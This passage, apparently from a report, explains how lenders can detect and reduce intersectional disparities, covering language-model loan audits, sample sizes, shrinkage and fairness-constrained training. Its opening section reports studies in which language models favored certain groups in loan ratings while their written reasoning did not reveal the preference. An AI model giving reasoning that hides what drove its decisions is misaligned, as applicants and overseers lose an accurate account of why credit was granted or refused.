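### Language models as loan officers

Researchers have recently begun testing how language models would decide loan applications, but few of these tests combine race and sex. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that five models favored women in loan decisions and two favored minority applicants, though neither preference appeared in the models' written reasoning. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) ran real mortgage applications through four models while varying the racial makeup of the neighborhood. Telling the models to avoid bias did not consistently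 reduce the disparities and sometimes increased them. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found no significant gap in mortgage approvals between Black and white applicants. It tested whether the effect of race varied with credit score, but not whether it varied with sex.

The main exception is *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, in which Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate applicants for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. The applicants had identical finances but differed in sex, race, age, citizenship and education. White men without degrees got the lowest average rating, 75.87, and Black women with degrees scored 2.94 points higher.

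On average, being a woman added 0.53 points, being Black 0.94 and having a degree 1.54. These add up to 3.01, almost exactly the gap between the top and bottom groups, but the sum would match the gap even if race and sex interacted. Suppose models gave Black women an extra point. Half of the women in the experiment are Black, so the average effect of being a woman would rise by half a point, and so would the average effect of being Black. The sum and the gap would both grow by one point. The match therefore rules out only a sizable interaction among all three characteristics together. To test for an interaction between race and sex, Chupilkin would need to compare the sex gap among Black applicants with the sex gap among white applicants.

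The differences are also small, and they are in ratings rather than decisions. The models received explicit information about each applicant's race and sex, which a lender's own system should not have.

### Whether separate checks would have found the harm

In Dietrich's uncontrolled mortgage data, the gap in denial rates between Black female and white male applications was larger than the sex gap alone at all 11 banks with enough data, by 0.2 to 29.7 percentage points. It was smaller than the race gap alone at ten of the 11. A bank that checked only sex could have missed a serious problem, but a bank that also checked race would usually have seen it. The same is true of the subprime loans in 2005, when the racial gap was too large to overlook.

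For the Spanish microloans, by contrast, a lender that checked each characteristic separately would have found every score within the limits. But six of the 40 comparisons within subgroups were outside them, and five of those six involved young borrowers.

None of these studies found a lender like the invented one, where outcomes look acceptable by race and by sex but Black women fare far worse. This is somewhat reassuring, but half of the banks in Dietrich's study had too few applications to test outcomes for Black women, and most of the language-model audits didn't include such a test.

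## Estimating rates when groups are small

The invented lender has 1,000 Black women among its applicants, which is plenty to estimate their approval rate reliably, but the number of applicants falls quickly as the groups get narrower.

The lender knows that it approved exactly 480 of these women. But chance plays a part in that number, and another 1,000 similar applicants would probably produce a slightly different one. For an approval rate p among n applicants, the usual 95% margin of error is:

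Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose the lender approves 48% of each of these groups:

| Group | Applicants | Margin | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1,000 | ±3 points | 45% to 51% |
| Black women aged 62 or over, if they are a fifth of the total | 200 | ±7 points | 41% to 55% |
| Black women of a religion held by 2% of applicants | 20 | ±22 points | 26% to 70% |

The range for the smallest group runs from about half the rate for Black women as a whole to the rate for white women, so the lender has learned almost nothing about how it treats that group.

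The formula fails for very small groups. If a lender refuses all five members of a group, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which implies that the lender would never approve anyone like them. An exact calculation shows that the true approval rate could be as high as 52%.

### How many applicants a test needs

Before testing a group, a lender can work out whether the test has a reasonable chance of finding anything. That chance is called the test's power, and analysts usually aim for 80%. Suppose the lender approves 65.6% of a comparison group and wants to detect a rate only four-fifths as high, or 52.5%. For two groups of equal size, the number of applicants needed in each is:

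n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With p₁ = 0.656 and p₂ = 0.525, the lender needs about 217 applicants per group. If the comparison group is much larger, the small group needs about 114. With 20 applicants, the lender would detect a real four-fifths shortfall about one time in five.

### The minimums in federal bank examinations

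Federal bank examiners work with much smaller numbers because they compare individual files, not rates. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), which the federal bank regulators share, tell examiners to collect refused applicants from a protected group and approved applicants from a comparison group:

| Refusals in the protected group | Files to read | Approvals in the comparison group | Minimum files to read |
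|---|---|---|---|
| 5–50 | All | 20–50 | 20 |
| 51–150 | 51–100 | 51–250 | 51 |
| More than 150 | 75–150 | More than 250 | 100 |

Examiners normally count refusals and approvals from the past 12 months. If there are fewer than five refusals or fewer than 20 approvals, they "need not attempt a transactional analysis", according to the main text on the website of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks. They can still ask agency staff about other ways to compare the files.

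Examiners concentrate on marginal applicants, who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. They rank the refused applicants by how close they came to approval, then look for approved applicants who were no better qualified. If they find even one such pair of applicants, they ask the lender to explain the difference. They can therefore review the files of a group of 20 women with ten refusals, although the group is far too small to give a reliable approval rate.

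File reviews are less useful when a model makes the decisions. The procedures then direct examiners mainly to overrides, where an employee departed from the model's result. If the invented lender's model gives Black women low scores and nobody overrides it, examiners may find no inconsistent treatment.

The disparate impact part of the 2009 procedures set no minimum sample, but it required a difference so large that it was "unlikely that it could have occurred by chance". The regulators have since dropped this part. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) handbook *Fair Lending* (2023) carries a notice that the agency removed its references to disparate impact as of July 14, 2025. The FDIC followed that August and now looks only for disparate treatment, according to Reg Report's *FDIC removes references to 'disparate impact'* (2025).

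The sample size tables are still in the FDIC's *Fair Lending*, a chapter of its August 2025 examination manual, and in an appendix to the OCC's handbook. The CFPB updated its review procedures for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on July 23, 2026, two days after its new rule took effect, but largely kept their structure, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026). A lender that wants to compare approval rates will have to choose its own minimum sample size.

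### False alarms and missed harm

A lender that tests many groups will find some gaps that are due only to chance. If it tests the 755 groups in the earlier example at the usual 5% level, it should expect about 38 false alarms even if it treats everyone alike. Because the groups overlap, the false alarms tend to come in clusters. For example, a chance run of refusals among older Black women on public assistance also lowers the approval rates for older Black women and for Black women on public assistance.

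The largest gap is especially misleading. Suppose a lender gives each of its 10,000 applicants the same 65.6% chance of approval, and the applicants fall evenly into 144 cells of about 69 people. Chance alone would typically produce a lowest rate of about 51% and a highest of about 81%. Their ratio of 0.63 looks worse than the invented lender's 0.67. Real cells vary in size, and the smallest would produce even more extreme rates.

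The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 755 tests, a gap counts only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.007% of the time. This keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5%. But to detect a four-fifths shortfall with 80% power, the lender now needs about 645 applicants per group instead of 217. Most of its cells are far smaller than that, so it would miss most of the real problems in them.

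Dropping small groups also prevents false alarms, but it means that harm to those groups goes undetected. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) notes that analysts often leave these groups out or merge them into a category such as "other". Nobody then looks for a remedy for problems that affect only those groups.

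The right balance depends on how the results will be used. A public accusation of discrimination needs a stricter standard than a lender's decision about which files to read. A lender deciding which files to read can accept some false alarms. A common method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, rather than the risk of having any. If five of 25 flagged groups turn out to be false alarms, the lender has wasted some reading time.

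### Adding years and checking on new data

The most obvious remedy is to combine several years of applications, which assumes that the lender's treatment of the group hasn't changed. If the lender approved 66% of a group for three years and then adopted a model that approves 48%, the four-year average is 61.5%, which hides most of the fall. A lender with 20 applicants a year from a group would also need almost 11 years to reach 217. FDIC examiners who rely on a lender's own review accept only its most recent two years of transactions.

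A lender that uses a model can do better by running this year's model on old applications and counting how many it would have approved. The lender then has to assume only that past applicants resemble current ones, not that its policy stayed the same. This doesn't work for decisions by loan officers, who can't judge thousands of old files again.

To reduce false alarms, the lender can split its data at random into two halves, so that both come from the same population. It searches one half for groups with low approval rates, then tests only those groups on the other half. Because the second half wasn't used to choose the groups, the search doesn't exaggerate the gaps found there.

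Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step. If the search produces one suspect group, the lender needs about 217 of its members in the second half, or 434 in total. That is fewer than the 645 it would need with the Bonferroni correction, but the advantage disappears if the search produces many suspect groups. If the lender can wait, it can also use next year's applications as the second half.

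### Shrinkage

Statisticians can also improve an estimate for a small group by moving its observed rate towards a prediction that draws on data from other groups. The smaller the group, the further they move the rate. This method, called shrinkage, assumes that the groups are similar enough for one group's rate to help predict another's.

Herlihy and colleagues give formulas for a version called empirical Bayes:

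Estimate = target + w × (observed rate − target)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

The target is an average of the groups' rates. σ is the standard error of the group's observed rate, and τ is the typical spread of the groups' true rates. The analyst estimates τ by subtracting the variation that chance would produce from the variation in the data. A large group has a small σ, so w is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the observed rate.

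Take a small lender with 250 applicants and exactly the same approval rates as the invented lender. It has 25 Black women and approves 12 of them. The formulas give a target of 64.93%, a τ of 5.12 points and a σ of 9.41 points for a cell of 25 people. So:

- w = 5.12² ÷ (5.12² + 9.41²) = 0.228
- Estimate = 64.93 + 0.228 × (48 − 64.93) = 61.1%

| | Approved | Observed rate | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
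| White men | 64 of 100 | 64% | 64.4% |
| White women | 70 of 100 | 70% | 67.7% |
| Black men | 18 of 25 | 72% | 66.5% |
| Black women | 12 of 25 | 48% | 61.1% |

The ratio of Black women's rate to Black men's rises from 0.67 to 0.92, and the interaction between race and sex goes from −30 points to −8.7. If the small lender treats applicants as the invented lender does, shrinkage has replaced a correct rate for Black women with one that is 13 points too high. With 1,000 Black women, the same method would give 48.5%, close to the observed rate.

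Analysts use shrinkage because it usually reduces the average error across many groups, since extreme rates in small groups are more often due to chance than to real differences. But a lender looking for one badly treated group is looking for an exception, and shrinkage changes the estimate most when that group is small.

### Testing shrinkage on hospital data

Herlihy and colleagues tested several methods on records of diabetes patients, where a model predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Four racial categories, four age bands and two sexes made 32 cells. Eight cells had fewer than ten patients in the sample, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

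Empirical Bayes, the related James–Stein method and the researchers' own method, structured regression, were all much more accurate than the observed rates, especially for cells of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best on the small cells. It predicts each cell's rate from its race, age and sex, and from other information, such as the average number of hospital visits. It also allows a cell's estimate to differ from that prediction, but penalizes the difference, so an estimate stays unusual only when the evidence for it is strong. With no penalty, the method returns the observed rates, and with a very large one it gives every cell the same rate. The researchers chose the penalty that best predicted data left out of the calculation.

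Structured regression also produced 95% ranges that were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about 95% of the time. Another method, which models the scores, gave narrower ranges but missed the true value too often. Herlihy and colleagues tested their method in only two settings, neither of them lending, and advise further checks before using it elsewhere.

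### Choosing what to shrink towards

In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) wanted to estimate differential fairness, which depends on the most extreme cells. The smallest cell in their census data had 9,216 people when they divided the data by gender, 963 when they added nationality, and five when they added race.

They compared several Bayesian models, which combine the data with a starting assumption and report how uncertain the result is. The simplest adds a small number, α, to each cell's counts of approvals and refusals:

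Smoothed rate = (approvals + α) ÷ (applicants + 2α)

When α is 1, a cell with no approvals among five applicants gets an estimated approval rate of 1/7, or 14%, instead of zero. Without smoothing, a single cell with no approvals would make ε, the measure of differential fairness, infinite.

Their preferred method is a hierarchical model. It predicts each cell's rate from its characteristics taken separately, then lets the cell depart from that prediction if the data justify it. To test the methods, they took 1% of each dataset and compared the resulting ε with an estimate from the full data. The second dataset came from COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The average errors in ε were:

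| Method | Census | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Smoothed rates | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.341 | 0.393 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.210 | 0.884 |

An error of 2.1 is more than nine times the ε of 0.223 that corresponds to the four-fifths ratio. The hierarchical model removed most of the error in the census data and about a quarter in the COMPAS data, while the neural network did worse than the observed rates in both. The researchers didn't know the true values, so they used the median of all the models' results on the full data in their place. That could favor methods that resemble most of the others.

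Logistic regression did well here, but it would fail badly on the invented lender. Without an interaction term, it would predict a 60% approval rate for Black women even if 25,000 of them applied. That gives an ε of 0.19, which is below the level corresponding to the four-fifths rule, instead of 0.62. The hierarchical model also starts from 60%, but data from 1,000 Black women would move its estimate towards 48%.

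### Working from single-characteristic data

A lender with too few people in each combination of characteristics may still have reliable figures for each characteristic separately. Those figures alone don't narrow down the approval rate for a combination much. For example, the invented lender's totals are consistent with any approval rate for Black women from 20% to 100%.

Molina and Loiseau (2022) show in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* that a lender can multiply the ratios for separate characteristics to get the ratio for their combination if the characteristics are statistically independent, both among all applicants and among applicants with the same outcome.

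The invented lender meets the first condition, because women are half of its applicants of each race. It fails the second because women are 40% of the Black applicants it approves but 52% of the white ones. The lender refuses Black applicants 1.21 times as often as white ones and refuses men and women equally often, so multiplying the ratios predicts a largest ratio of 1.21. The lender actually refuses Black women 1.86 times as often as Black men, which the method misses because its assumptions rule out any interaction between race and sex.

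Molina and Loiseau also prove bounds that allow for some failure of these conditions. The bounds use a measure of how strongly the characteristics are related, which an analyst can estimate from the whole dataset without having many people in every cell. But the bounds are wide, and a chosen share of comparisons may exceed them. If that share is 10%, one of the bounds for the invented lender is a ratio of about 3.6, nearly twice the worst actual ratio.

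They tested their methods on 1990 census data with eight characteristics at a time, using samples of up to 2,000 people. The simple multiplication came reasonably close to the true result on average, but they concede that their bounds are "not very effective". The smoothed result depended mostly on α and hardly changed when the true disparity did. Smoothing gives any group with nobody in the sample a rate of 50%, whatever α is, so the results can miss the worst-treated group if it is one of these. Němeček and colleagues likewise warn that smoothed differential fairness becomes uninformative when there are many characteristics.

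Molina and Loiseau have a more promising idea, which is to keep some characteristics together. Their algorithm starts with each characteristic separate and merges them step by step, as long as every merged group has enough data. At each step it chooses the merger that brings the data closest to meeting the conditions. The invented lender could measure all four combinations of race and sex directly and treat only religion as separate. It would then find the gap for Black women but still miss one that affected only Black women of a particular religion. In the census experiments, merging improved the estimates.

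### Testing for the interaction directly

A lender that wants to know whether race and sex interact should test for an interaction before shrinking its estimates. Herlihy and colleagues check whether adding interactions improves a model's fit by more than chance would explain. For the small lender with 250 applicants, the observed interaction is −30 points, with a 95% range from about −59 to −1. The range barely excludes zero, but it gives the lender a reason to look further. Someone who saw only the shrunken figure of −8.7 might have dismissed the interaction.

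Failing to find an interaction doesn't prove there is none. In the hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups in how often the model missed patients who would return, but they concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the model treated the groups equally. The small lender should therefore report the number of approvals and applicants in each cell, the observed rate with its range, and the shrunken estimate. The shrunken estimates can help it choose which groups to investigate first, but an estimate that shows little disparity is a poor reason to stop investigating.

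The lender also has to account for repeat applications by the same person. Herlihy and colleagues analyzed speech recognition errors in 4,282 recordings of Black and white men and women. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers, and when they averaged the results for each speaker, the data no longer supported an interaction. A card issuer could make the same mistake if some people apply several times a year and it treats each application as independent, because ten refusals of one woman provide much less information about her group than refusals of ten different women.

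## Training a credit model under constraints for many groups

A lender that finds a disparity in its model's decisions can train a new model with built-in limits on disparity. This is fairly simple for two groups but much harder for hundreds of overlapping groups.

Ordinary training looks for the model that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases, where a mistake means approving someone who would default or refusing someone who would repay. Constrained training adds a condition for each group g:

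Minimize the share of decisions that are mistakes

subject to, for every group g: share(g) × |overall approval rate − approval rate of g| ≤ γ

These conditions use subgroup fairness, but a developer could use another measure. If the invented lender sets γ at 0.01, its current model violates the conditions for Black women, white women, Black applicants and white applicants, and meets the other four.

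### Putting a price on each violation

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the conditions into penalties. Each condition gets a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ (lambda), and the computer looks for the model with the lowest total:

Total = error rate + sum over groups of λ(g) × (score of g − γ)

Suppose model A makes mistakes in 10% of cases and exceeds the limit for Black women by 0.0076, while model B makes mistakes in 10.5% of cases and exactly meets that limit. If only the limit for Black women has a penalty weight, and that weight is 0.5, model A's total is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.0076 = 0.1038, which is lower and therefore better than model B's 0.105. If the weight rises to 1, model A's total becomes 0.1076 and model B has the lower total.

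The computer therefore has to find penalty weights just large enough to make the model respect every limit. A limit the model meets easily gets a weight of zero. Each group needs two weights, one for an approval rate that is too low and one for a rate that is too high.

### Why one condition per group becomes unworkable

The 755 groups in the earlier example would need 1,510 penalty weights, which a computer can handle. But one of the census datasets that Němeček and colleagues used in 2026 has 12 protected characteristics and 56 million possible groups. Kearns and colleagues explain that an earlier method, which adjusts a separate penalty weight for every group, becomes impractical at this scale.

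*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) warns that a thousand or more constraints could make the best solution poor or even impossible to find. "Impossible" is too strong for limits on approval rates, because a model that approves everyone, or no one, meets all of them, as Kearns and colleagues point out. The greater danger is that any other models that meet the limits are almost as useless.

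The developer also has to restrict which groups the constraints cover. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of everyone it misjudged. Training cannot remove that unfairness, so they consider only groups defined by applying a fixed kind of rule to protected characteristics.

### The learner and the auditor

Kearns and colleagues avoid listing every condition by using two algorithms, which they call the learner and the auditor. For approval rates, the method works like this:

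1. The learner trains a model to make as few mistakes as possible, with no penalties.
2. The auditor searches for the group with the highest unfairness score. At the invented lender, this would be Black women, tied with white women.
3. If that score is above γ, the auditor puts a penalty on that group alone.
4. The learner trains a new model that takes the penalty into account.
5. The auditor checks the average of all the models so far and penalizes whichever group now has the highest score. The two algorithms repeat these steps until no group is far above the limit.

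In step 4, each mistake adds 1 to the learner's loss before the penalty is applied. Black women are a tenth of applicants, so a penalty of λ lowers the loss from approving a Black woman by 0.9λ and raises the loss from approving anyone else by 0.1λ. Without a penalty, the learner would approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. If λ is 0.2, it would approve Black women with more than a 41% chance and everyone else with more than a 51% chance.

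This example assumes that the model can use race and sex as inputs, which the method of Kearns and colleagues allows. A credit model can't use them, so it would have to achieve a similar effect indirectly, for instance by giving less weight to long service with one employer. Whether a lender may use protected data even during training is a separate legal question.

The learner responds to the average of all the penalties so far, not just the latest one. Otherwise it might fix the problem for Black women, create one for older men, fix that, and bring back the first. Kearns and colleagues treat the process as a game in which the learner tries to lower the total and the auditor tries to raise it. They prove that the averages settle at a point where neither can do much better. The result is a mixture of the models from all the rounds, from which the lender would pick one at random for each applicant.

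The method has two versions. The first has a guaranteed limit on the number of rounds it needs, but by the paper's formula that limit would be about 100 million rounds for a dataset of 1,994 records, with a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence. The second, called fictitious play, needs only one retraining and one search per round. Kearns and colleagues tested this version, although they can prove only that it eventually converges.

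### Why the auditor can miss a group

Kearns and colleagues prove that the auditor's task is as hard as "agnostic learning", the task of finding the rule that best predicts an outcome, even if no rule predicts it perfectly. Here the outcome is the lender's decision, and the rule predicts it from whether the applicant belongs to a particular group.

Suppose a lender approves only Black men and white women, in a population split evenly across the four combinations of race and sex. Guessing its decisions by tossing a coin will be right half the time. Guessing that it refuses Black women and approves everyone else will be right 75% of the time, because Black women have an unusual approval rate. In general, a group helps to predict decisions if and only if its approval rate is unusual. An algorithm that can find groups with unusual approval rates can therefore also find groups that help to predict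 decisions, and vice versa.

Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can always solve agnostic learning in reasonable time, even for groups defined by simple conjunctions such as "Black and female and over 62". The same is therefore true of auditing.

This matters little to a lender with 755 groups, which can check them all. It matters more when there are many characteristics, or when groups are defined by weighted sums, because the auditor then has to use a shortcut such as regression. Shortcuts often work well on real data, but they may miss a badly treated group. If the auditor does report one, anyone can confirm it by counting approvals.

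Němeček and colleagues tested GerryFair, the software written by Kearns and colleagues, on samples of 50,000 people from five census datasets. They compared it with their own slower search, which had almost three hours per run. When both looked for groups defined by weighted sums, the slower search consistently found notably more unfairness. Němeček and colleagues conclude that GerryFair might label a model fair when someone could show that it is not.

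### The experiment on crime data

Kearns and colleagues tested their method on the Communities and Crime dataset, whose 1,994 records each describe an American community, not a person. The model used 122 features to predict whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime. They treated 18 of these features as protected, including the community's racial makeup, the average incomes of different racial groups and the racial makeup of its police force. The auditor could choose any group defined by a weighted sum of these 18 features, which allows more than 10⁴³ groups.

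Unfairness in this experiment concerned false alarms, where the model wrongly labels a low-crime community as high-crime. Most runs had settled down after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. By varying γ, Kearns and colleagues obtained a range of models between these extremes:

| | Error rate | Highest unfairness score found |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model | About 12% | 0.025 |
| Fairest useful model | About 21% | 0 |
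| Predicting low crime everywhere | About 30% | 0 |

A score of 0.025 could mean a ten-point gap in the rate of false alarms for a group whose low-crime communities make up a quarter of the dataset. Removing all the unfairness the auditor could find increased errors by about three-quarters. That is a large increase, but there were many options in between that removed less of the unfairness and added fewer errors.

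The top two rows show models at opposite ends of a trade-off, not one model before and after adjustment. Kearns and colleagues also measured everything on the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would perform on new communities.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues got more encouraging results in a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018). They generally found large gains in fairness with a mild loss of accuracy. They also found that models trained with fairness constraints only on single characteristics were still substantially unfair to subgroups.

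### Listing the groups in advance

Yang and colleagues took a more direct approach and tested it on credit data. They listed the groups that occur in the data and adjusted the penalties for violating all the groups' constraints together. One version of the method retrains the model in every round. The other, called the plug-in version, estimates each person's probabilities once and then changes only the rule that turns them into decisions.

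Their credit dataset covers 1,000 people in Germany and records whether each had good credit. The protected characteristics are age, sex and foreign-worker status. Yang and colleagues got roughly the same balance of accuracy and fairness as the method of Kearns and colleagues, but much faster. These are average training times in seconds:

| Dataset | Protected characteristics | Plug-in version | Retraining version | Kearns and colleagues |
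|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 3 | 13 | 40 | 822 |
| Law school | 3 | 18 | 49 | 1,674 |
| Census income | 7 | 700 | 817 | 2,214 |

The plug-in version was 63 times as fast on the credit data but only three times as fast on the census data. This is probably because three yes-or-no characteristics produce at most 26 groups, while seven produce up to 2,186. Listing the groups is probably better for a lender that checks only race, sex and age.

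The plug-in version uses a separate decision rule for each cell, which is a serious drawback for lenders because they would have to apply a different standard to Black women than to white women. Yang and colleagues prove that the most accurate model that meets the limits generally needs such separate rules, even if the limits cover only single characteristics.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) shortens the list of groups by selecting in advance only single-characteristic groups and groups that meet a minimum size. The method compares the full distribution of predictions for each group, so it can detect a difference in scores even when approval rates match. A developer who uses it still has to set the minimum size.

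### Adding only the conditions a model breaks

Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimization, a technique for problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The computer starts with no fairness conditions. Whenever it finds a promising model, it searches for the worst-treated group. If that group is over the limit, the computer adds a condition for it, rejects the model and continues the search.

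This resembles the method of Kearns and colleagues, but each condition is a strict rule instead of a penalty, and the result is one model instead of a random mixture of models. On the dataset with 56 million groups, the method needed an average of only ten conditions when it searched for groups defined by conjunctions. No run on any of the five datasets needed more than 47.

The number of conditions is small partly because the method weights groups by size. With γ at 0.01, as in most of these tests, it never adds a condition for a group below 1% of the population, so the results don't show that ten conditions would be enough to protect every small group.

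Models trained with fairness limits were modestly less accurate than models trained without them, and on some datasets the difference was negligible. On one dataset, GerryFair produced a less accurate model that also broke the limit on its own training data. All five datasets came from a 2018 census survey of California and covered outcomes such as income and employment, so none of the results concern credit.

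Groups defined by conjunctions are also easier to understand than groups defined by weighted sums. For a dataset on travel times, the search for conjunctions found that the worst disparity involved white women, while the search for weighted sums returned a formula with 18 coefficients.

### Fixing one characteristic while worsening another

Suppose the invented lender trains a model only to close its race gap. The lender must approve 140 more Black applicants to raise their approval rate to 67%. If all 140 are men, the approval rate for Black men rises from 72% to 86%, while the rate for Black women stays at 48%. This closes the race gap but creates a sex gap, because the lender now approves 68.4% of men and 65.6% of women.

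The same problem occurs in real data. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 methods for improving fairness on five datasets, each with two protected characteristics. When a method was applied to one characteristic, fairness on the other got worse in 57.5% of tests on average. In 29.1% of tests, the decline was large and statistically significant.

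One of the five datasets covers 30,000 credit card customers and records whether they defaulted, with sex and age as the protected characteristics. It had the worst results. Reducing the sex gap worsened the age gap in 84.1% of tests, and reducing the age gap worsened the sex gap in 76.5%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the harm is greater when people who are advantaged on one characteristic tend to be disadvantaged on the other. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation between sex and age in the credit card data is only −0.07, and two medical datasets with almost identical correlations had very different results.

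One of the methods, "reject option classification," changes decisions near the cutoff, giving the favorable outcome to the disadvantaged group and the unfavorable one to the advantaged group. Chen and colleagues point out that people with one advantaged and one disadvantaged characteristic, such as white women and nonwhite men, are often near the cutoff. If the developer targets only sex, white women gain and nonwhite men lose, which widens the race gap.

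The paper's description of the datasets lists default as the "favorable" outcome for the credit card data, the reverse of how a lender would see it. This doesn't change the size of the gap on two of the three fairness measures, but the third compares customers who defaulted, whereas a lender would want to compare those who repaid. A method that steers disadvantaged people toward the "favorable" outcome would also make them more likely to be classified as likely to default.

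Chen and colleagues then applied each method to both characteristics together and measured the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated cells. These are results for six of the 11 methods:

| Method | How it works | Tests in which the gap between cells narrowed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAAT | Combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness | 98.3% | −0.4% |
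| FairMask | Replaces people's recorded protected characteristics with predicted ones | 93.3% | −0.4% |
| Reweighting | Changes how much each training record counts | 90.0% | −0.2% |
| Equalized odds processing | Changes some decisions after training | 85.0% | −1.6% |
| Meta fair classifier | Adds fairness to the training objective | 28.3% | −9.4% |
| Reject option classification | Changes decisions near the cutoff | 6.7% | −6.1% |

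Reweighting looks the most practical for a lender, because it requires people's protected characteristics only during training. But even MAAT cut the gap in favorable outcomes by only 29% on average, which would reduce the invented lender's 24-point gap to 17 points.

Accuracy fell by an average of 2.1% with one characteristic and only slightly more, 2.4%, with two. But the loss in F1 score roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%. This version of the F1 score gives equal weight to how well a model identifies each outcome, which matters in credit because defaults are uncommon. A model that predicted no defaults would be right about 78% of the credit card customers but useless to the lender.

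### Limits that fail on new applicants

A model can meet every limit on past applicants and still break some of them on the next year's applicants. Němeček and colleagues' models met their limit almost exactly in training, but on new data the worst group exceeded it, usually by less than half of the limit. Yang and colleagues found that their plug-in version broke its limits on new data more often than their retraining version.

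The simplest precaution is to set a stricter limit in training. If violations on new data tend to reach 1.5 times the training limit, a lender that wants to stay below 0.01 should train with a limit of about 0.0067. It should then check the result on applicants whose records it didn't use for training.

Small groups cause a more basic problem, because gaps in the training data can arise by chance, and a model that removes such a gap is fitting noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls this "fairness overfitting" and proposes a training method, SAFER, that mostly ignores gaps that chance could explain.

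The paper's matching measure counts only the part of a gap that exceeds its margin of error. For Black women at the invented lender, that would be about 16 of the 19.6 points that separate them from everyone else. For a group of 20 people with the same approval rate, it would be zero, because the margin of error is wider than the gap. SAFER applies a similar test during training and adds a small penalty that doesn't depend on the evidence.

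In tests with many small groups, SAFER balanced fairness and accuracy better than the methods it was compared with. It also preserved the model's performance when there was no clear unfairness to fix. But a small group that faces discrimination gets little protection until the lender has more data about it.

### Equality by refusing more people

The hypothetical lender could satisfy every condition on approval rates by lowering the rates for the other three groups to 48%, the rate for Black women. It would then refuse 1,760 more people, all of them white applicants or Black men, and would approve no more Black women than before.

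Training discourages this to some extent, because refusing good borrowers counts as an error. But the stricter the constraints, the more errors training will allow in order to meet them. The trade-off that Kearns and colleagues report includes only the overall error rate, so it doesn't show which groups were harmed by the extra errors.

Chen and colleagues used this kind of leveling down as a benchmark. They took ordinary models and replaced more and more of their predictions with the most common outcome, which shrinks the gaps between groups by making the model equally bad for everyone. A worthwhile method should offer a better trade-off between fairness and performance than this benchmark. On average, the 11 methods did so in only 52.4% of cases, and in 18.4% they made both fairness and performance worse. MAAT did best, beating the benchmark in 81.2% of cases.

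A developer can avoid rewarding leveling down by using methods, described by Gohar and Cheng, that minimize the error for the worst-served group instead of making groups equal. Raising a better-served group's error doesn't help meet that goal. But these methods don't guarantee a smaller gap between groups, and the result may depend on a group whose repayment is hard to predict. A lender that keeps limits on approval rates should at least compare the number of approvals in each group before and after training, because a rise in Black women's share of approvals doesn't help them if no more of them are approved.

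### Decisions that depend on chance

Choosing between models at random can make approval rates equal across groups even if every model is unfair. Suppose one model approves all Black men and white women and no one else, and another approves all Black women and white men and no one else. If the lender tosses a coin to choose a model for each applicant, everyone in these four groups has a 50% chance of approval.

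The mixtures from Kearns and colleagues can contain thousands of models, and an applicant whom 60% of them would approve has a 60% chance of getting the loan. The method of Yang and colleagues also produces a mixture. A lender would find it hard to justify the result to someone it refused. It has to give rejected applicants reasons, and the true reason would include the random choice of model. The same applicant might also be approved if she applied again the next day with the same file. Kearns and colleagues don't discuss how to explain such decisions to applicants.

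A lender could pick one model from the mixture and use it for everyone, but the fairness guarantee applies only to the mixture. In the coin-toss example, either model alone would be as unfair as possible. The lender would therefore have to retest the chosen model from the beginning.

Němeček and colleagues avoid the problem by training a single model that gives the same applicant the same answer every time. They can also simplify the model by penalizing the number of features it uses. When the limits covered conjunctions, this removed 54% of the features on average, usually with little change in accuracy. A lender could then tell a refused applicant exactly which factors counted against her. But their main tests used simple models that add up weighted features, and allowed up to four hours to train each one on 10,000 people. When they tried models made of several if-then rules, they sometimes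 had difficulty finding one that performed well in that time.

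## What a lender may do about a disparity it finds

Suppose the invented lender finds that it approves only 48% of Black women and wants to change that. It could add race and sex to its model, use them only while building the model, look for another model with a smaller gap, or start a lending program for the people it has been turning away. Since Regulation B dropped its effects test in July 2026, it has not required a lender to take any of these steps, and it prohibits some of them.

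### Race or sex as a model input

Adding race and sex to a model can make it more accurate for groups whose risk it estimates poorly. When Coots and colleagues included race and gender in a model using their data on personal loans, its risk estimates matched actual default rates in every group. Prices based on those estimates would have removed the disparities between equally creditworthy borrowers. They present the result only as an illustration, because a lender could not legally use such a model.

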